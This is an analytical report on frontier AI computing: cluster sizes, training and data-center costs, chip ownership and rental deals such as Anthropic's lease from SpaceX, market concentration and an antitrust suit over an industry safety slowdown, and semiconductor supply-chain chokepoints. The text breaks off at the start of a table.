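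In late November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW for its computing equipment alone, compared with the average of about 800 MW used by the whole city of San Diego. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was second in computing capacity, at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. The order can change quickly. At the start of the month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind an Amazon site at 1,037 MW. Each power estimate has only about an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the Amazon site may not have been larger.

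Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to forecast that the leading system of June 2026 would have 300,000 chips and 500,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 had about 440,000 chips and 1.1 million H100-equivalents that month, although several companies share it and it may not work as a single cluster. The same trends imply a system with 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 GW of power in 2030. Pilz and colleagues considered the power the hardest of these to obtain, since no existing industrial facility uses that much.

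The Chinese sites that outsiders can measure are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 5% of Colossus 2's latest figure, and needs two and a half times as much power per H100-equivalent. Larger Chinese sites may exist. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* relays a Bloomberg report, from a single unnamed source, that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a 1 GW site with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. If its chips are about as efficient as Horinger's, the full site would hold a little under half a million H100-equivalents, or about a third of Colossus 2's total.

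### How large clusters would be if chips had kept their old pace

Clusters grew after single processors stopped getting much faster, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the slowdown caused the growth. One way to test this is to calculate how many chips the leading systems would have needed if processors had kept improving at their earlier pace.

In this calculation, the old pace is that of Dennard scaling. Twice the transistors and a 40% faster clock could make each generation of chips 2.8 times as fast for the same power, if all the transistors did useful arithmetic. With a new generation every two years, speed per chip would grow 1.67-fold a year. The calculation also assumes that memory and networks keep up, and that developers want the same total speed they actually built, which grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips must then grow each year by a factor of 2.5 divided by the yearly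 growth in speed per chip.

| Chip improvement from 2019 | Speed per chip, each year | Chips per cluster, each year | Chips per cluster, after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ×1 | ×2.5 | ×244 |
| As it happened | ×1.6 | ×1.56 | ×15 |
| Dennard's pace instead | ×1.67 | ×1.49 | ×11 |
| Dennard's clock gains added to the actual improvement | ×1.89 | ×1.32 | ×5 |

The second and third rows are close because AI chips gained speed almost as fast in these years as they would have under the old rule, through shorter number formats, matrix instructions and larger power budgets. Even in the last row, which adds the old clock gains to these improvements, clusters grow fivefold in six years. The slowdown therefore explains only part of the growth in chip numbers since 2019.

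The end of single-chip scaling explains more of the growth in clusters over the longer period since 2005. If clock rates had kept rising by 40% every two years until the H100 came out in 2022, and designers had made all their other improvements too, the H100 would be about 17.5 times as fast. Developers would still train on clusters, but much smaller ones. A cluster as fast as Colossus would need about 11,400 chips instead of 200,000, and a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 1,700 H100s instead of 29,000.

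This result depends heavily on how fast clock rates are assumed to rise. Around 2001, Intel's clock rates were on course to rise by nearly 60% a year. If that had lasted until 2022, fewer than a hundred chips could match Colossus. But Intel got part of that increase by cutting each instruction into shorter steps, which raises the clock rate more than the amount of work done, so the 40% rule is a fairer guide. The factor of 17.5 may even be somewhat too high, because it is based on AI chips' clock rates staying flat since 2005, while those of graphics chips rose somewhat.

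### Slower chips or higher spending

These numbers can support a strong case that the slowdown was decisive. If each of the faster chips cost as much and used as much power as a real H100, the 11,400-chip version of Colossus would cost about $400 million and use 17 MW. That price is less than the US government paid for Frontier or El Capitan, so a public laboratory could have owned a cluster equal to the largest company cluster of 2025.

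The slowdown also greatly increased the electricity that training clusters need. Each year, the leading systems did 1.34 times as much work per watt as the year before, compared with 1.67 times under Dennard scaling. If efficiency had improved at the old rate for six years, Colossus would have needed about 80 MW instead of 300. Without the slowdown, developers might not need gigawatt sites yet, and finding such sites is a barrier to entry.

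But this argument assumes that companies would have stopped at the same total speed. A company with $7 billion to spend could have bought 200,000 of the faster chips and trained a much larger model. A laboratory with $600 million would still have had less than a tenth of the computing power. Even the full factor of 17.5 equals only about three years of growth at the pace of the leading clusters.

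The timing also suggests that spending drove the growth of clusters. Clock rates stalled in the mid-2000s, yet AlexNet needed only two graphics cards in 2012, and AI systems with more than 10,000 chips were still rare in 2019. The expected return on a larger cluster rose around 2020, when researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as developers add training compute, data and parameters. These scaling laws gave companies reason to expect a better model before they paid for the hardware. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle that followed, in which products such as GPT-3 and GitHub's Copilot attracted investment that paid for larger clusters and better models, which attracted more users and money. By the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in computing infrastructure had doubled from 0.7% to 1.4%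 of US GDP.

The best evidence for this view is that companies' leading systems grew much faster than public ones, although both sectors faced the same limits of semiconductor physics and could buy the same generations of chips. Larger budgets can explain that difference, but slower improvement in chips can't, because it affected both sectors.

It is much harder to say what companies would have spent if computing had been 17 times cheaper. They might have reached useful models earlier and attracted even more investment, or settled for the same models at a lower price. Data that start in 2019 can't show which, because the slowdown had already begun. The data best fit an explanation in which the slowdown made large training runs more expensive for both public laboratories and companies, and the rise in private spending determined who could still afford them.

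## Who pays for, owns and rents the clusters, and how many developers remain

The cost of a training run depends on whether it includes the full price of the chips or only the value they lose during the run. The hardware behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $800 million to buy. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the final training run cost only about $40 million in lost hardware value and electricity. A developer that can rent a cluster for a few months therefore needs far less capital than one that must buy it. The companies that own the most AI chips are mostly not the ones that train the best-known models on them.

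### What a developer pays for

Chips still have value after a training run, but they lose some of it as better chips come out. Cottier and colleagues assumed a loss of about 28% a year, in line with the improvement in GPU performance per dollar. For a run much shorter than a year, the cost is then roughly

hardware cost of run ≈ value of the cluster at the start × length of run in years × 0.32

where 0.32 is the continuous rate that adds up to a 28% loss over a full year. Take again the run of 10²⁶ FLOP, with 29,000 H100s for 100 days. At Colossus's hardware cost of $35,000 per chip, the cluster's price is about $1 billion, and the run uses up 9% of it, or $90 million. Renting the same chips at $2 an hour would cost about $140 million. Cottier and colleagues also found that rental prices gave higher estimates, by a factor of two on average.

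The estimates cover 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. The cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). On that trend, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. On average, AI chips accounted for 44% of the cost, the rest of the servers for 29%, the network between them for 17% and energy for 9%.

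Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of developing four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, rather than just the cost of the final training run. Research staff accounted for 29–49% of the total, including their equity, and computing hardware for 47–64%. OpenAI credited 25 people for GPT-3 and 284 for GPT-4, while hardware costs for development rose from $4 million to $90 million, so staff costs largely kept pace with computing costs.

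Most of the computing budget now goes to experiments. Before a developer commits to a large run, it tests ideas at smaller scales, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| Company and period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs of released models |
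|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The figures for OpenAI are less certain because Epoch AI took them from investor documents that journalists saw in 2024. Those documents included forecasts for the last months of the year, and Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI was spreading its research costs over. The largest final training run, for GPT-4.5, probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, running 65,000 chips for 120 days would have cost about $370 million.

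These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of the computation performed is probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a well-prepared final run. Still, a company that could afford one frontier-sized run but no experiments would be unlikely to know what to train.

Developers also pay to run their models for customers. The table shows the expenses of Anthropic, a leading developer, and two smaller Chinese developers. Epoch AI compiled the figures from press reports on Anthropic and from the Chinese companies' own filings.

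| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,500 million | $53 million | $27 million |
| R&D compute | $4,100 million (42% of expenses) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Inference compute | $2,700 million (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2,900 million (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
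| Other | | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
| Total expenses | $9,700 million | $314 million | $312 million |

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

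Much of this money pays for data centers. A typical one with 1 GW of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. With the up-front cost spread over the life of the equipment, Epoch AI estimates a total of about $8.5 billion a year, 60% of it for servers. Such a site holds about 480,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. At the average American industrial price of 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total, so a developer can easily afford the power if it can find a site with a large enough connection. The lifetime of the computing equipment affects the budget much more. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if owners have to replace the equipment after three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

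### Why high fixed costs favor a few firms

Developing a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Economists call this a fixed cost, as opposed to the variable cost of each additional answer. With fixed cost F, sales of q units and a variable cost of c per unit, the average cost of a unit is

F / q + c

which falls as sales grow. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models therefore tends toward natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could.

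Anthropic's 2025 accounts show how strong the effect is. The company spent about $7 billion on R&D compute, staff and other costs that don't depend directly on sales, plus 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue. With $4.5 billion in revenue, its total costs were $2.16 per dollar of revenue. With ten times the revenue and the same fixed costs, the total would have been 76 cents per dollar. A company with the larger revenue could make a comfortable profit at prices that would leave the smaller one with heavy losses.

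Vipra and Korinek describe other advantages that the leaders have. One model can write code, plan holidays and answer medical questions, so a developer can spread its costs over many markets. A newcomer has to hire many of its experts from the leaders and usually pay them more. The leaders have also become secretive about their methods, which makes copying harder. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier, where models cost less and more people know how to build them.

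Frontier AI has been more competitive than the theory of natural monopoly suggests. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes fierce competition among the leading companies and a risk that the market will tip toward one winner. *Neural Network Effects* (2024), Korinek's summary of that paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, counts at least 14 companies with models in the leading class.

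One reason may be that variable costs are high. Inference costs 60 cents per dollar of revenue, while distributing another copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing. A lead in models is also short-lived. OpenAI had a large head start in 2023, but by August 2026 Anthropic had nearly caught up in revenue, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Vipra and Korinek had predicted that first movers would keep their advantage only if they continued to invest heavily, but OpenAI did so and still lost most of its revenue lead.

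The market has also grown enough to cover very large fixed costs. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. If 40% remained after inference, as it did for Anthropic in 2025, the two would have $42 billion a year for everything else. That would pay for six developers with Anthropic's 2025 fixed costs. But OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion. If half of it goes to R&D, as it did in 2025, $42 billion would support fewer than two developers that each spend $25 billion a year on R&D compute.

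More than two frontier developers exist because customers aren't their only source of money. Google and Meta can fund their AI laboratories from advertising, and investors cover the losses of the others. The number of frontier developers could therefore fall quickly if investors stopped covering those losses, even without any change in the technology.

### Owners of the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five American companies are hyperscalers, which own very large fleets of data centers. Epoch AI estimated their holdings from chip sales, financial reports and analysts' figures, but its estimates don't cover every owner.

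According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

All the hyperscalers except Meta rent out a large part of their computing capacity as cloud services. Few others could match their spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected investment for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, including power contracts, leases and the upkeep of existing systems. In June, Epoch AI calculated that their investment was on track to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter, though they can borrow the difference.

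### Users of the chips

The companies that use the most computing power for frontier AI are a different group. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
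| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges of the top four overlap, so their order isn't certain. OpenAI's figure has the firmest basis, because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centers: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this capacity into chips by assuming that OpenAI's fleet had the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales. As a check, a second estimate based on OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is very close to the capacity-based figure.

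The estimate for Anthropic relies partly on an investor memo from its rival OpenAI, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% as large as OpenAI's, but Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and many of its chips are cheaper ones from Amazon and Google. Amazon's Project Rainier site in Indiana, which Anthropic probably has mostly to itself, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a total of around a million H100-equivalents for Anthropic is plausible.

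The main difficulty for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab is sharing chips with the rest of their parent companies. Meta uses similar chips to choose what people see on Instagram. About half of Google's AI capacity goes to its cloud business, and the rest supports advertising and search as well as its AI lab. So although Google owned about three times as much computing capacity as OpenAI used, its AI lab may have had less than OpenAI.

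### Followers with smaller budgets

A developer can build strong models with much less computing power than these five companies have. Z.ai spent about one twenty-third as much on R&D compute in a year as OpenAI did in 2024. Yet in October 2026, its GLM-5.3 scored highest on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It was six to seven months behind the best closed models. Cybersecurity is only one skill, however, and Z.ai has obtained more computing power since that year, so its earlier spending doesn't show what GLM-5.3 cost.

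Followers may save money because the leaders have already discovered what works. They can read published research, hire people who know the methods, study a competitor's model or train on its answers (distillation). Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model. A company that skips experiments by learning from others would be expected to spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs.

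MiniMax's share is about twice OpenAI's, but much of the difference comes from one family of video models. Excluding that family lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, which is an underestimate because Denain and Wu couldn't remove the family's experiments from the total. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Uncertain figures from three companies aren't enough to determine how much followers save, but the difference in total spending is far too large to be an estimation error.

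The number of remaining frontier developers depends on the criteria used. By computing power, there were five clear leaders at the end of 2025. Microsoft and Amazon may also have large programs, but Epoch AI couldn't estimate how much of their capacity goes to those programs. Adding these two and the six Chinese firms that Epoch AI treats as the country's leaders brings the count to 13. That is close to INET's count of 14 in 2024, though the two lists use different criteria. AI revenue is uneven within this larger group. The six Chinese firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

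### How developers get clusters they can't afford to buy

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. MiniMax uses only cloud services for its R&D, and Z.ai has relied mostly on them.

Renting lets a young company use far more equipment than it could afford to buy. In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was below $9 billion a year, it announced plans for $50 billion of computing infrastructure in the United States. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing these plans. Investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the investors.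 If Anthropic stops paying, the company can sell or re-lease the machines, and Broadcom, which makes the TPUs with Google, covers most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

Investors also accepted $4.5 billion of the debt without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest. The largest guaranteed part, $24 billion, pays 5.75%. The 2.75-point difference would come to $660 million a year on $24 billion, but this overstates the value of the guarantee because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

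In a similar arrangement for the buildings, five projects borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct 1.43 GW of capacity. Fluidstack, a specialist cloud company, will rent this capacity and pass it on to Anthropic. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

Capital therefore seems less of a barrier than one might expect from the price of a cluster, at least for a company with fast-growing revenue and a supplier willing to back it financially. A newcomer with neither would have to pay more for capital or might find no lenders. Google supplies Anthropic with chips, provides financial guarantees for part of its buildings and competes with it through Google DeepMind.

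### Anthropic's lease from SpaceX

Anthropic also rents from another competitor. In May 2026, SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1, the record cluster of early 2025, and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX told investors that the deal would earn money from unused capacity. SpaceX owned Colossus 1 but hadn't been able to make it useful for its own models. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers.

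The initial price was $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly $5.30 per chip-hour. That is well above the usual $2 for an H100, though some of the chips are newer and faster. Anthropic and SpaceX have since enlarged the deal several times. Anthropic filed an updated prospectus on November 10, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covers in *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). It lists a maximum of $120.5 billion through 2029 and about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything in December. For comparison, Anthropic spent an average of about $3.3 billion a month on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

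Although the commitment is large, either Anthropic or SpaceX can end the contracts with 90 days' notice after an initial period. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the companies' filings and found that this period now ends later. Under the terms SpaceX described in June, either company could have left by early November 2026. Under the terms Anthropic filed in October, the companies can first give notice in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, so the agreements could end in early April and at the end of May. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. In November, after reports that Anthropic might leave in mid-2027, he said SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite.

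### Who can refuse whom

SpaceX could seriously harm the developer by ending the lease. Ninety days is about the length of a large training run, and a developer that lost this much capacity would have to choose between using the rest for research and using it to serve customers. It could not easily rent the same capacity elsewhere, because supply was already tight in the spring of 2026, when Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that rental prices had risen by about 30% that year.

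But SpaceX would lose a lot too. It now gets more than half of its revenue from these rentals and has pushed some of its own AI projects aside, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). The tight market would help it find another tenant, but few could pay $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX and Anthropic depend on each other for now, but the balance could change quickly if SpaceX's own models became more profitable or Anthropic finished enough of its other sites.

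The hyperscalers have similar power over their customers, usually with longer contracts. A cloud company could hold back a competitor without breaking a contract, by declining to expand it or by giving its own laboratory the newest chips first. Vipra and Korinek warned about this kind of vertical integration, in which a company supplies its own competitors.

Large developers protect themselves by using several suppliers. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in 2026, and Anthropic added CoreWeave and SpaceX. This protects them only partly, because the suppliers' chips aren't interchangeable. Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably made up about half of Anthropic's fleet by power at the end of 2025, and software tuned for them must be adapted to run well on Nvidia's or Google's chips.

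Cloud companies also earn money from sales of their tenants' models, which gives them another reason to keep those tenants. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models to their customers, and in 2025 Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million as their share of the revenue. A cloud company that refused a leading developer would lose rent, commissions and probably some customers.

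Small developers have much less bargaining power. MiniMax spent about as much on R&D compute in nine months as Anthropic will pay SpaceX every day and a half from December. A cloud company could turn away a customer of that size and lose little revenue, or serve its larger customers first when chips are scarce.

### How much of the world's computing power the leaders could absorb

The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch's central estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then. If owners take three months to install new chips, perhaps 16 million were running, and the five would have used 38% of that capacity. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running, and the five used just over half.

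The remaining capacity ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, recommendation systems, image and video generators, and scientific programs. This capacity matters for competition because an entrant could in principle outbid these users for chips. xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, did something similar and was probably fifth in the world in computing power by the end of 2025. Its move into renting out data centers is less encouraging for entrants, because it had one of the largest clusters in the world and still found it more profitable to let a competitor use part of it.

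Specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack also make entry easier, because a developer can rent from them instead of from a hyperscaler that competes with it. Renting from them doesn't make a developer independent of the hyperscalers, however. Fluidstack's data centers for Anthropic rely on Google's guarantee, and the five largest owners increased their share of the world's capacity even as the specialist companies grew.

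The leaders could use up the remaining capacity within a few years. Epoch AI's article from May 2026 gives a simple example. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their use every year, while the world total triples. After t years, their share is

20% × (4/3)ᵗ

which doubles in about two and a half years and exceeds 80% after five. OpenAI did quadruple its capacity in both 2024 and 2025, and the world total roughly tripled in 2025, so the growth rates are realistic as a starting point. Anthropic has been growing even faster. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Reuters, says that it plans to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over ten years.

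Two developers are unlikely to reach 80% of the world's capacity by 2031, though. Google and Meta together own about a third of it, and if they kept even two-thirds of that for themselves, the two developers, who rent their capacity, couldn't get to 80%. The hyperscalers would also have to keep building at the present rate. AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, close to 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leaders had absorbed everyone else's share, fourfold growth in their computing power would require investment to more than double every year. That seems possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

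The leaders' growth will more likely slow before they reach such a share. They could still take much of the chip supply now available to smaller developers, who would face higher prices or have to use older chips. New developers may therefore find it harder to reach the frontier in the next few years than in the last few, even if the number of chips worldwide keeps rising.

### Coordination, oversight and concentrated power

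A small group of developers can reach an agreement more easily than a large one. Five companies form ten pairs that have to trust each other, while 13 form 78. Cottier and colleagues counted easier coordination on responsible development as an advantage of rising costs, but they worried that the public would have little control over a powerful technology developed by so few companies.

Vipra and Korinek argue that competition can make AI less safe. A company that fears losing its lead may release models sooner and spend less on safety research. A dominant company has less reason to do so, and would bear more of the losses from an accident itself. But a monopolist can also raise prices and gain influence over its regulators, and a hidden fault in its model could affect every business that uses it. They therefore suggest treating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with rules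 on price, quality and equal access. Their later paper adds that concentration could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power if AI becomes capable enough.

The conditions that make coordination easier can also make it illegal. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together for the sake of safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying U.S. subscribers to those services.

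The plaintiffs argue that the rivals agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which reduces the value of a subscription. They object to a private agreement that would, in the complaint's words, "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they accept that each company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

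Much depends on whether the leaders agreed to anything. American antitrust law generally allows competitors to reach the same decision separately and to ask the government for the same rules. Public support for an essay is weaker evidence of an agreement than a contract or a shared schedule, so the plaintiffs will probably need to show that the companies made a commitment. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior employees of several leading developers, who described intense pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort. That statement could equally help the defense, because it was addressed to the government. Amodei had recognized the difficulty and wrote that the government should mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them.

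The rental contracts complicate any such case, since each of the four companies rents computing power to or from another. SpaceX rents to Anthropic and Google, and Google rents to Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies have ordinary business reasons to discuss how much capacity a competitor will need and when. A supplier could also slow a competitor's training by delivering less capacity, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the reason was safety, commercial advantage or a shortage of chips.

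An agreement among these four would still leave out Meta and the followers. If the best open-weight models are about half a year behind, the leaders could lose their advantage within months of pausing. The followers might also slow down, because part of their speed comes from copying what the leaders have found, but nobody has measured how large that part is.

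## The supply chain behind the clusters and its chokepoints

Anthropic can rent computing power from Amazon, Google or SpaceX, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the AI processors that all three use. Several other steps in the supply chain also depend on very few companies. A step is a chokepoint if it has so few suppliers that one of them, or its government, can stop the rest of the chain. Other steps are only short of capacity in 2026, and a few years of investment should relieve the shortages.

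### From lithography machine to finished chip

Chipmakers build circuits on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, by projecting patterns of light onto it layer after layer. The smallest detail that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process. Take k as 0.33. Older deep-ultraviolet machines, with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and an aperture of 1.35, then print details of about 47 nanometers. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and with the usual aperture of 0.33 their limit is also about 13.5 nanometers. The newest EUV machines have an aperture of 0.55 and reach 8 nanometers, according to LaPedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*.

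Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The light comes from tiny drops of molten tin, which a laser hits tens of thousands of times a second. ASML and its suppliers took more than a decade to go from a first prototype to machines reliable enough for a factory, and a rival would have to repeat much of that work. Even ASML's customers adopt new machines slowly. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) names Intel as the first to use the newest type in volume production, for certain layers of one processor family.

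A chipmaker without EUV can expose the same layer several times with older machines, which is slower and more expensive. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, does this. Epoch AI puts SMIC's densest process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. It doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030.

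A chokepoint can be a much smaller business than the companies that depend on it. ASML had sales of €7.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Nvidia, whose AI chips all depend on ASML's machines, had revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives it 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier, with Samsung at 6% and SMIC at 5%. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) forecasts a share of only 44% for 2026, because the research firm IDC also counts packaging companies and firms that manufacture their own chips in its market total. Both figures understate TSMC's position in AI because they include simple chips for cars and household appliances,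 while Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all rely on TSMC for their leading AI processors.

Catching up with TSMC takes more than money and machines. Samsung has both, but too few of the chips on its 2-nanometer wafers work for it to win many advanced orders. Its share of the foundry market has slipped from 8% to 6% since mid-2025. A newcomer would need several years to build a factory before its engineers could start on such problems.

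The processor needs fast memory, which is supplied by high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of the DRAM chips that serve as ordinary working memory in phones and computers. Three companies make nearly all HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33% and Micron's at 18%. Samsung had 15% a year earlier, so an established maker can gain share quickly. A newcomer has to learn to make good DRAM and then to stack it. China's CXMT increased its share of the DRAM market from 4% to 10% over the same year, but Chinese HBM is still about two generations behind.

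In advanced packaging, a manufacturer mounts processor dies and memory stacks on an interposer, a piece of silicon with thousands of fine wires. TSMC dominates this step too, with its CoWoS process, and aims for 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month. Its largest packages are growing from 5.5 times the maximum size of a single die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, so the same area of interposer will yield about 60% fewer of them. Other firms, including Amkor and SPIL, can do some of this work, and several companies make the substrate that connects the package to a circuit board, but adding capacity takes time. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, would expand its production for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold at an existing site. The extra capacity is due in the third quarter of 2028.

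Chip design has more competitors. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s in computing power, and Huawei will produce 1.5 million, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Google's TPUs are a stronger challenge. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s, or about a third of Nvidia's quarterly average for the year. Amazon and AMD also sell or rent out their own AI chips. A new design typically takes two or three years, and its owner then has to persuade developers to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

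Networking is fairly open to competition. Nvidia and Broadcom make most of the switch chips for AI clusters, and many companies make the optical modules that turn electrical signals into light. Some of the largest module makers are Chinese, which gives China some power over American clusters.

### Power and grid connection

Nvidia's 2026 output would need about 19 GW of electricity at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, but the true figure will be somewhat lower because Rubin chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that all AI computing uses tens of gigawatts, similar to New York state's power use.

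Developers can afford the electricity but struggle to get a gigawatt to one place soon enough. They have built working data centers on empty land in less than two years, while a large grid connection can take longer. They can install gas turbines, as SpaceX did for Colossus 2, but three manufacturers make most of the large ones and have long waiting lists. Developers can also avoid relying on the grid by using smaller turbines, batteries or fuel cells, usually at a higher price.

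No company or government controls electric power everywhere. A utility or local council can block one site, but the developer can then look for another. Power is therefore a local limit, though a serious one for a developer that wants all its chips on one campus.

### Which steps are chokepoints

| Step | Leading suppliers | Governments that could halt it | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands; United States, through American parts | Chokepoint, probably into the 2030s |
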